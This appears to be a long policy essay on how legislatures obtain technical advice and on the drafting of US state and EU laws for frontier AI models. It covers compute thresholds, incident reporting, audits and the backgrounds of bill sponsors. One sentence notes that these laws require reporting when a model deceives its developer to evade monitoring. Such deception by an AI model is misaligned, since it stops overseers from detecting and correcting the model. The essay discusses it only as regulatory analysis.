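The GAO audits government programmes, and since 2002 it has also carried out technology assessments, starting with biometric checks at the border. It created a science and technology unit with 49 staff in 2019. By August 2023 the unit had 157, compared with the cap of 143 that Congress had placed on OTA's own employees for most of OTA's last decade. In April 2025 the GAO published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment. The GAO concluded that developers disclose too little about their energy and water use, and it offered policy options much as OTA did.

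Blair thinks the GAO's work lacks some of OTA's strengths, such as its peer review and its access to outside advisers. Michael McCord, a member of a panel that reviewed Congress's scientific advice, says in Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* that the GAO is fundamentally designed to look backward rather than to assess what may lie ahead. An auditor's approach is more useful for judging whether a border fence works than for assessing a technology that nobody has yet deployed.

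The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and explains existing knowledge, usually quickly. It had 543 employees covering all subjects, not only science, in the 2019 financial year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. In June 2025 it published a comparison of American and foreign approaches to regulating AI. One employee who had also worked at the Office of Technology Assessment told The New Atlantis that the research service used to call anything that took about two weeks a "major project". That pace suits a member facing a vote next month, but leaves little time to gather experts who disagree and find out why.

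Congress can also commission studies from the National Academies, whose panels of eminent scientists usually have to agree on a recommendation. Agreement gives their conclusions authority, but it may hide the disagreements a legislator most needs to know about. Attempts to revive OTA have failed. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for it, but the final law provided nothing.

### Four European offices

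OTA served as a model for similar bodies in many European parliaments, according to the Center for American Progress. The four bodies below differ mainly in how much of the work legislators do themselves.

| Body and starting year | Who chooses the subjects | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|
| France: OPECST, 1983 | Leaders, committees and groups of members in either chamber | Members of both chambers, with staff |
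| European Parliament: STOA, 1987 | A panel of members | Mostly outside researchers under contract |
| UK: POST, 1989 | A board of MPs, peers, outside scientists and officials | Staff and visiting doctoral students |
| Germany: TAB, 1990 | The Bundestag's research committee | A research institute in Karlsruhe under contract |

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is best known for briefings of about four pages, which outside specialists review. It makes no recommendations. Early in 2025 it published briefings on AI in mental healthcare. The briefings are much easier to read than an OTA report, but they are too short to test competing claims in much depth.

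In Germany, each party group on the research committee has a member who follows TAB's work, and the committee normally chooses subjects by consensus. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the committee asked TAB for a study of it and received one within about three months, in April 2023. Technology assessment therefore does not have to involve delays as long as OTA's, although a study of an established technology can be more thorough.

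In June 2020, STOA, the European Parliament's science and technology panel, published a study by the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor on whether EU data protection law was suitable for AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act ten months later, so the study could have influenced the Act, but the timing doesn't show that it did.

France's OPECST has 18 deputies and 18 senators. A few of them lead each inquiry, question the experts and sign the report, which usually makes recommendations. Three members from rival parties (the National Rally, the Republicans and the Socialists) wrote its November 2024 report on AI and agreed on 18 recommendations. Writing a report forces members to understand the subject well enough to defend what they wrote, whatever they studied at university. Politicians also decide which evidence to emphasise, so an OPECST report depends more on their judgement than an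 OTA report did.

The clearest case of an advisory body influencing a law also comes from France. In 1990, after protests had stopped the search for a place to bury nuclear waste, the deputy Christian Bataille examined the problem for OPECST. As a legislator, he could act on his own advice, and he steered a bill through the National Assembly. The resulting 1991 law, which bears his name, required 15 years of research into the alternatives before any decision.

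No controlled study seems to have measured how any of these offices affects legislation. The evidence consists mostly of individual cases like Bataille's and the opinions of users, and people remember influential reports better than ignored ones.

### Who testifies, and what committees cite

Congress also gets advice in public from the witnesses its committees invite. In the records that Ban and colleagues collected, a quarter of witnesses came from government agencies, 17% from companies, trade associations and farming groups, and only 8% from universities and think tanks. Committees invited relatively more researchers and officials when they had no particular bill before them, and relatively more witnesses from trade unions, trade associations and membership groups when they were considering one.

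Ban and colleagues interpret this to mean that a committee wants analysis before it takes a position and afterwards wants to know who will support the bill. Technical advice probably has the most influence in the earlier period, which is also when scientist MPs influenced Britain's embryology law.

Politics also affects which experts testify. When the president's party didn't control the House, the share of witnesses from government agencies fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share from universities and think tanks rose by two. Officials and researchers tend to use the most analytical language, so committees were partly replacing one source of analysis with another. However, analytical language is measured by counting words associated with analysis, which doesn't show whether the testimony is accurate.

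*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 congressional documents (committee reports since 1995 and hearings since 2001) and found that the two parties' committees cite largely different papers. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite at least one scientific paper than those from Republican-controlled committees. If this is a ratio of odds, as is usual for the paper's method, a committee that cited science in 20% of its documents under Republicans would do so in about 31% under Democrats. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, the committee made an average of 196 more citations in the following two-year term.

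Only 5% to 6% of the papers were cited by both parties. Committees cited most papers only once, and a single citation can't come from both parties, so the overlap would have been only 12% to 13% even if party had made no difference. Among papers with at least two citations, the parties shared 31%, compared with an expected 59%. The gap remained when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles, so differences in subject don't fully explain it.

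Trust may be part of the reason. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. The Brennan Center reports that congressional staff of both parties trust Congress's own support agencies. Even the most ideological staff trusted these agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their views. Members who would dismiss a finding from a university may therefore consider it if it comes from a neutral office.

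As in the trial that put researchers in touch with Congress, a citation doesn't prove that anyone used the research, and a committee can learn a great deal from a briefing without citing anything. Many of the documents are hearing records, in which a citation may come from a witness rather than a member. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, so part of the difference may come from whom the parties invite. Scientists in the United States are mostly Democrats, and may do more research on questions that interest Democrats. Because the data begin in the year OTA closed, they can't show whether the parties shared more evidence while OTA was open.

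### Politicians who acted on research

In a 2021 paper, Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini reported experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities that directly tested whether politicians use research. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies, and changed their beliefs after seeing the findings. The officials valued studies with larger samples more, so they could judge at least one sign of quality.

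In the other experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. The result is strong evidence that research can change policy, since the information was the only systematic difference between these mayors and the others.

But reminder letters, like the veterans' bills in Zelizer's briefing experiments, have hardly any opponents. They are also cheap and simple, and a mayor can send them without a legislature's approval. The researchers chose the question and supplied a clear answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mayors would have asked the question themselves.

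### Someone has to ask

Whether an advisory body can replace trained members depends largely on who is allowed to raise a question. Suppose a bill contains a technical flaw, and the legislature fixes it whenever someone asks the right question and gets a correct answer. An untrained member asks that question 20% of the time and a trained member 60%. The answer is correct 50% of the time without an advisory body and 90% with one.

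| Advice available | Flaws fixed with an untrained member | Flaws fixed with a trained member | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory body | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| A body that only answers members' questions | 18% | 54% | 36 points |
| A body that also raises half the questions members miss | 54% | 72% | 18 points |

Legislators with technical training are more valuable when a parliament's advisory body waits for questions, because they make better use of it. There is less need for them when the body raises questions itself, since an untrained member with that kind of support does as well as a trained member whose advisers only respond.

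Senator Daniel Inouye defended OTA in 1995 by asking how many of his colleagues could identify the relevant questions in highly scientific material, yet its studies usually began with a request from a committee chair. OTA's staff did sometimes suggest subjects informally to congressional staff. In the late 1970s, Peterson had tried to make the office less dependent on chairs' requests by drawing up a list of long-term priorities, based partly on advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. According to Blair, the committee chairs on the board thought the list would make it harder to get their own work done. An office with more freedom would probably catch more problems, but members would have less control over it and less reason to pay for it.

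Even a freer office can't take part in every conversation between legislators. The New Atlantis retells a story about Vernon Ehlers, a physicist and Republican congressman, who met a fellow Republican who planned to cut the National Science Foundation's budget. The colleague objected to the foundation funding research on "ATMs" and gambling. Ehlers explained that the research was about asynchronous transfer mode, a method of sending data, and the mathematics of games. A good assistant could also have corrected the colleague, but only if he had mentioned his plan to one.

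Congress's leaders have sometimes cited members like Ehlers as a reason not to have an advisory body. When asked about reviving OTA, a spokesman for Dennis Hastert, then Speaker of the House, said Hastert saw Ehlers and Sherwood Boehlert, the chair of the Science Committee, as a "clearinghouse for what science says". Boehlert had previously worked in public relations, so the role evidently did not require technical training. Ehlers and Boehlert both supported bills to bring OTA back.

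Other members with technical training have wanted more advice. Ambrose (2016) reports in *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* that Bill Foster, a physicist, took up the campaign to revive the office after Rush Holt, another physicist, left Congress. Physicists may want this advice because they are more aware than their colleagues of how much they don't know about other fields.

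Staff usually read an advisory body's answer for the member. OTA condensed its reports to a single page for busy legislators, and one representative asked whether the page could be double-spaced. In AAAS's *“Where’s the science?” asks Congress’s only PhD scientist*, Foster advises scientists to give long papers to staff, who are often key to deciding a member's position. This division of labour works well enough for routine questions, and a member needs no technical training to use it.

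A legislator's technical training matters more when an advisory body reaches conclusions that her party dislikes. Republicans who disliked the Office of Technology Assessment's reports on missile defence could dismiss them as the work of liberals, and Democrats had little reason to look for errors in reports they liked. A Republican legislator trained in physics could have checked the calculations and told her party whether they were right.

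## The technical choices an AI law has to make

The case for electing more technically trained legislators assumes that laws about technology depend on technical facts. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024) similarly write in *Assessing the State of AI Policy* that most policymakers cannot judge whether an AI technology is safe, and so must depend on experts. Four recent laws on the most powerful AI models show how much of a law depends on technical judgement.

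Of the four, only California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The table draws on the official texts in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the copy of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the EU Act as adopted in 2024.

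| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (safety frameworks and audits 2028) | August 2025 |
| Training computation that brings a model under the law's frontier or systemic-risk rules | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue that brings fuller duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test |
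| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Who can change the computation figure | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

The three state laws work in much the same way. A large developer publishes a "framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them, and must then follow it. None of the laws sets a minimum safety standard.

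### Facts, drafting and values

Each choice in these laws combines several kinds of question:

| Choice | Technical fact | Legal drafting | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | How well does training computation predict what a model can do? | Who is responsible when one company modifies another's model? | How many harmless models is it worth covering to catch a dangerous one? |
| Companies covered | What does training such a model cost? | Do affiliates' revenues count? | Should smaller companies have lighter duties? |
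| Incidents | What can a thief do with a stolen model? | Must harm have happened already? | How many deaths make a catastrophe? |
| Reporting time | How soon can a company tell what went wrong? | Does the clock start at discovery or at suspicion? | How many false alarms are acceptable? |
| Auditors | Can outsiders find the faults that matter? | What counts as a conflict of interest? | How much may companies keep secret? |
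| Updates | How fast is the technology changing? | How far can an agency go without a new law? | Should officials or elected members decide? |

Each of the six choices involves a technical question, and the premise holds to that extent, but an engineer could answer all six questions without knowing what the law should require.

### Counting operations

Ideally a law would cover models according to what they can do, but before training, developers can't be certain of that, although they know roughly how much computation they will use. California has told its Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, does well on the first two criteria.

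A language model learns by predicting text, which it processes in small pieces called tokens. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the model learns from its error. The total is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

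6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is well above the European threshold but only about a third of the American one. A developer would reach 10²⁶ by training a model with about 670 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens.

The arithmetic is simple, but it is easy to use the wrong parameter count, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, needs about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. Someone who used the advertised trillion would get 9 × 10²⁵, which is twenty times too high.

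### What the count leaves out

Developers often continue training a model after the first long run, using selected examples or rewards to refine it. The state laws count this later work, but they deal less well with work by a second company. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, which puts the finished model over the threshold. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to cross that threshold. Neither company has, so the model would apparently be a frontier model with no frontier developer.

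The European Commission addressed a similar problem in guidelines it published in July 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

None of the thresholds includes the computation used when a model runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, so two models with the same training may differ greatly in what they can do. An early State Senate print of New York's bill would have required developers to test whether running a model with more computation increased the risk of serious harm, but the final Act doesn't require this.

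The early print also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability, and training it may take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes New York's adoption of California's definition of a covered model, which removed this provision. The EU Act's preamble partly addresses distillation by counting the computation that developers use to generate artificial training data.

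### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold lets increasingly capable models escape.

Falling prices are a poor guide to how fast the computation needed to train a model of a given capability is falling, because cheaper chips and price competition can also lower prices. The table therefore uses two illustrative rates of decline, threefold and tenfold a year, to show how many training operations a later model would need to match one trained today with 10²⁶.

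| Yearly fall in training needed | After one year | After two years | Time to fall below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |

Even at the slower rate, a model as capable as today's would fall below the American threshold almost immediately and below the European one in about two years. But leading developers keep using more computation, so ordinary commercial models will start to cross both thresholds. A threshold should fall over time if the goal is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, and rise if the goal is to cover only the most advanced models.

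California's legislators chose the second aim but acknowledged in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

A threshold in dollars goes out of date too. The early New York print applied to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours for 10²⁶ operations. Renting that much chip time would cost $139 million at $2 an hour, but $69 million at $1. A fall in rental prices could therefore exempt an equally powerful model from the law.

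### What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it

In July 2025, California's bill counted any theft of a model's weights (its parameters) as a critical safety incident. By September, it counted a theft only if it caused death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this change among those made "to address opposition concerns". New York and Illinois then used the same narrower wording.

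Under the final definition, developers don't have to report the theft of a model's weights alone. Anyone who has worked with these models could see why that is a problem. Weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them, remove the safeguards and use them months later, and the developer can't get them back. The authorities would want to know about the theft at once. Legislators had a broader rule in the earlier text and gave it up to reduce opposition, so ignorance doesn't explain the change.

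The laws also require a report when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone at the company has to make that technical judgement before the government hears about the incident.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from having good reason to believe one has happened. All three require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting systems in New York and Illinois must collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Three days seems enough to provide this information, and the developer can amend the report later. Finding the full cause might take months, so even 15 days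 wouldn't be enough for a complete account. The choice between the two deadlines depends mostly on how much the state values early warning.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but in New York and Illinois only those with revenue above $500 million face civil penalties for failing to report. A company could raise billions from investors, train a very powerful model and have almost no revenue because it has nothing on sale yet. If it concealed an incident, it would break the law without facing those penalties. The July 2025 version of California's bill had no revenue test, but the committee added one to protect smaller start-ups.

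### Who checks the developers

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as the law's most notable addition. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have experience employing specialists in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework but does not assess the quality of that framework.

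California also considered audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. They would have started in 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Illinois chose 2028. Technical knowledge would help predict how many competent auditors there will be by then, but so would knowledge of the labour market.

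The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would require yearly outside audits and have a state office accredit the auditors. From 2029, developers could use only accredited auditors. This would make it harder for them to pick a lenient one, but the state would need staff who can tell a competent auditor from a poor one.

### Where the numbers came from

Legislators seem to have inherited or bargained over most of the numbers:

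| Provision | Earlier source | What legislators did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | A 2023 executive order by President Biden | All three states adopted it |
| $500 million in revenue | A $100 million test added in a California committee | California raised it to meet opponents' concerns, and the other two states followed |
| 15 days | California's bill before the July 2025 committee changes | California kept it |
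| 72 hours | The early New York print | New York kept it and Illinois adopted it |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | 100 people in earlier California and New York texts | California halved it, and the other two states followed |
| Yearly audit | California's vetoed 2024 bill and the early New York print | California and New York dropped it, and Illinois enacted it |

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use its 10²⁶ figure. They even keep its phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which counts a very simple calculation the same as a much more precise one.

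Outside experts influenced the laws' general approach more than their specific numbers. After vetoing the 2024 bill, California's governor asked a working group of experts for a report, and SB 53 adopted key elements of it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". Amendments then brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). However, New York kept the 72-hour deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the marked departures from California's law.

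The states copied much more than definitions. The California Legislature's vetoed 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, opens with praise for the state's leadership in AI and its "remarkable public and private universities". SB 53 includes the same praise, and New York's final text adapts it to New York and repeats California's hopes for AI in wildfire forecasting. Illinois's audit clause closely matches the one New York had dropped, including the 90-day grace period for companies that newly qualify.

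Copying can spread good drafting to legislatures with few specialists, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on the other two. But these records show at what stage a number changed, not which member, aide or lobbyist suggested it, so they can't show whether a technically trained person was responsible. They do show that an expert who influences the first state's definition may also influence the definitions in two more states.

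### Mistakes that someone could have caught

The clearest errors in the Illinois Act are legal ones that a careful lawyer could have caught without knowing anything about AI. The Act keeps whistleblower reports made "under Section 30" out of public records, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. It penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but never defines the term. New York's Act uses the same undefined term in almost the same sentence, so Illinois probably copied it. The Illinois Act also requires large developers to summarise risk assessments made under their safety frameworks from January 2027, but doesn't require them to have those frameworks until 2028.

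Noticing a less obvious problem required both kinds of knowledge. Illinois shortened California's definition of a frontier developer and left out the words that tie the computation to the person who used it. The new version covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the computation used in the original training run. On one reading, a student who spends an afternoon adjusting a freely available frontier model would be a frontier developer and would have to publish a report and disclose incidents.

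A court might well reject that reading. The shorter wording also has an advantage, because it could cover the second company in the earlier example, which California's wording seems to miss. But a lawyer who didn't know that people routinely modify other developers' models would have little reason to notice either effect. This is the best example in these texts of a flaw that technical knowledge could have prevented, since an engineer on the staff could have explained it in a few minutes.

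### Leaving the details to an agency

Legislators could avoid some of these problems by setting the aim and letting an agency fill in the details. An agency can employ people who follow the technology full time, and it can revise a rule without waiting for a new bill. The EU Act delegates the most. It lets the Commission change the compute threshold and apply the strictest duties to a model below that threshold. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

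The American states are more cautious. The July 2025 version of California's bill let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power in response to opposition, and the Department of Technology can now only recommend changes. Its first report is due by January 2027. In Illinois, an earlier bill, *SB3312*, would have given the state's technology department a similar role. The final Act gives that role to the emergency management agency, whose first report is due in 2029.

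New York's new office within its Department of Financial Services has more power, because it can write rules to carry out the Act and consider further reporting requirements, although the 10²⁶ threshold remains in the statute. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would also have the office set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028.

The main objection to delegation is that it only moves the shortage of expertise elsewhere. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with fires and earthquakes. Its staff may know no more than legislators do about whether a model's deception signals serious danger. Dickinson cites an argument that existing agencies lack the expertise to regulate emerging technologies and therefore turn to industry experts. He adds that rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky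 that agencies often avoid it, leaving old rules in place.

These are good reasons to keep expectations modest, but they don't show that a legislature would do better. Dickinson would rely more on courts and general law, but a judge would lack the same knowledge and would usually hear the question only after someone had been harmed. Moving the shortage of knowledge can also make it easier to fix, because one office with ten specialists can serve a whole state, while voters would have to elect specialists one district at a time.

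New York and Illinois could pay for such an office with the fees they charge large developers to cover the cost of administering the law. If an office of 20 people cost $5 million a year and ten companies split the cost equally, each would pay $500,000, or at most 0.1% of its revenue. The office would still have to compete with those companies for staff.

Legislators also have to tell an agency the purpose of its updates. California has asked its Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier", which probably means recommending higher thresholds over time. An agency told to cover every model above a given level of danger would have to lower the threshold. If the law let officials change the threshold without stating a purpose, they would be deciding which companies to regulate, even if the change looked technical.

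## Who has written AI bills, and on which side

The names of the members who led AI bills are public, although the texts of the laws don't show who chose a particular threshold or deadline. These members don't divide for and against regulation by technical training, so such training doesn't appear to push legislators reliably in either direction.

### Ten people behind the main measures

Almost every position on AI has engineers who support it, so a fair comparison starts with prominent measures and then looks at who led them. The table leaves out Illinois's law, whose text comes mostly from California and New York.

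| Measure | Led by | Party | Education | Earlier work | Effect on developers' duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) and SB 53 (2025) | Scott Wiener | Democrat | Law | Lawyer, latterly for San Francisco | Adds |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Alex Bores (Assembly) | Democrat | Computer science | Palantir, a data analysis company | Adds |
| | Andrew Gounardes (Senate) | Democrat | Law | Lawyer in local government | Adds |
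| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024), House sponsors | Brianna Titone | Democrat | Geochemistry | Geologist | Adds |
| | Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Law | Environmental lawyer | Adds |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Giovanni Capriglione | Republican | Physics and business | Investment | Adds a few |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws (failed 2025) | Ted Cruz (Senate) | Republican | Law | Lawyer, including for Texas | Removes |
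| | Jay Obernolte (House) | Republican | Engineering and AI | Founder of a video game company | Removes |
| EU AI Act (2024), Parliament's negotiators | Brando Benifei | Social Democrat | Law | Party politics | Adds |
| | Dragoș Tudorache | Liberal | Law | Judge and official | Adds |

Obernolte was a leading defender of the moratorium, not its formal sponsor, because a committee produced the House text.

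Bores, Titone, Capriglione and Obernolte are the four of the ten with a technical background. Three of those four led measures that add duties, as did five of the other six. Their positions follow party more closely than technical background. All five American Democrats wanted new duties. Two of the three Republicans wanted to remove duties, and the third wrote a light law that mostly bans using AI to intentionally cause certain harms.

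The table is enough to show that technical training doesn't determine which side a legislator takes. Obernolte and Bores took opposite sides although both have graduate degrees in computing, and Wiener, whose training is entirely different, took the same side as Bores.

The table covers too few members to rule out an effect of training. Even if all four technically trained members had wanted new duties and only two of the other six had, the gap of 67 percentage points would not be statistically significant by the usual test (p ≈ 0.08). Their positions also aren't independent, since several members worked on the same bill. A real test would need to compare the sponsors of hundreds of bills within each party.

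### A lawyer with technical help

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom objected that it singled out large models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

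Wiener was able to write the bill without a computing degree because he had outside help. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which a computer scientist runs. The bill contained a technical provision that California's later law lacks. Someone who modified another company's model would become responsible for the result at a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to the one-third rule the European Commission adopted a year later.

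The provisions on distillation and run-time computation that New York dropped from Bores's bill also suggest that its author, or an adviser, knew the technology well. Both states' legislatures had good technical material but dropped it in reaching a law that the governor would sign. Another engineer wouldn't have prevented that at the drafting stage, but might have in the final negotiations.

People with far more technical knowledge than any legislator also disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and LeCun opposed it. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, which may have influenced him, but Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic legislator and a lawyer like Wiener, was another prominent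 opponent. She had also opposed the Stop Online Piracy Act.

The disagreement was partly about facts, such as how soon models could become dangerous, and partly about how much innovation to risk for safety. Expertise didn't settle the factual questions, because nobody had good evidence about models that didn't exist yet.

### Obernolte and the fight over state laws

Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and spent decades running a company that makes video games. He favours preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. He argues that a small company can't follow fifty sets of rules. He may know this problem first-hand, but the argument is about the cost of compliance, and any business owner could make it.

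In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz tied the provision to federal broadband money, but senators then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The news outlet NOTUS reports that Congress rejected limits on state AI laws twice in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them. It also calls "national regulatory framework for AI" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. That description fits a moratorium that doesn't replace the state laws it blocks, but a national law could also impose duties of its own. "Removes" in the table therefore describes the 2025 proposal, not every form of preemption.

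Neither vote in 2025 would help a researcher compare members with and without technical training. The House voted on the moratorium as part of a huge tax and spending package, and one Republican who supported the package, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. In the Senate, Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once it had clearly lost.

The bills of 2026 are harder to place on one side. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats were split in June between compromising with Republicans and seeking much broader regulation, and that a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft. In July, House members from both parties introduced a narrower bill that would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*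 (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they took it from a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act.

### Other trained members of Congress

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has degrees in computer science and law. In 2024 he and Obernolte led a House task force on AI, whose 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans agreed on a long report. Within six months Obernolte was defending the moratorium, while Lieu and every other House Democrat voted against the budget bill containing it. Their shared training may have helped them agree on how AI works, but they still disagreed about which level of government should regulate it.

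Bill Foster, the physicist, is the best example of a member whose expertise suited a particular bill. He designed computer chips as a scientist, and in 2025 he helped lead a bill to require location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad, to make it harder for smugglers to divert them to China. He could judge from experience whether such checks were feasible. But the lead sponsors were Bill Huizenga in the House, a Republican without that experience, and Tom Cotton in the Senate, a lawyer. They may have relied on Foster, or on the many outside specialists who had proposed the same thing.

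Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, studied economics and ran car dealerships before entering politics. He began a master's course in machine learning in his seventies, while serving in the House, so the training can't explain why he entered politics or why voters first elected him. He has since worked on transparency rules for AI developers, and in September 2026 he and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). But Beyer presumably took the course because he already cared about AI, and that interest, rather than the training, could explain his later work on it.

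A background in technology does not necessarily make Republicans trust the industry. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican with two engineering degrees from MIT, founded a technology company, as Obernolte did. Yet he complains that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

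### What local officials thought in 2022 and 2023

A survey can include many more politicians than a list of sponsors. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose in both parties:

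| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |

The gap between the parties halved in a year, from 32 points to 16. Each round covered different officials, so the figures don't track individuals, and Hatz and colleagues couldn't confirm statistically that Republicans had moved more than Democrats. Still, a change this large in one year is a reason not to treat any politician's position on AI as settled by background. The figures are also more than three years old.

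Hatz and colleagues then estimated how party and education related to each answer, after allowing for age, sex, race and the kind of place the official served. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Republicans scored about 0.73 points lower than Democrats on whether the government should regulate AI. Education made no significant difference.

Party was also significantly related to support for 13 of the 15 specific policies in the survey, including safety rules for AI systems and audits of hiring software. Education was related to support for only one, stricter data privacy rules. Each extra level of education raised that support by 0.12, so an official with a graduate degree would score about 0.23 higher than one with only a college degree.

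Only about a third of the officials saw each specific policy, so Hatz and colleagues could have missed modest effects on those policy questions. But all the officials answered the general question about regulation, so they would very probably have detected an effect there as large as the one on privacy.

Education was more closely related to what officials expected AI to do. More educated officials expected more surveillance and better transport, and worried less about a war between great powers. Democrats and Republicans held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but disagreed about policy. These results are roughly what one would expect if technical training improved legislators' understanding of a problem without changing their politics.

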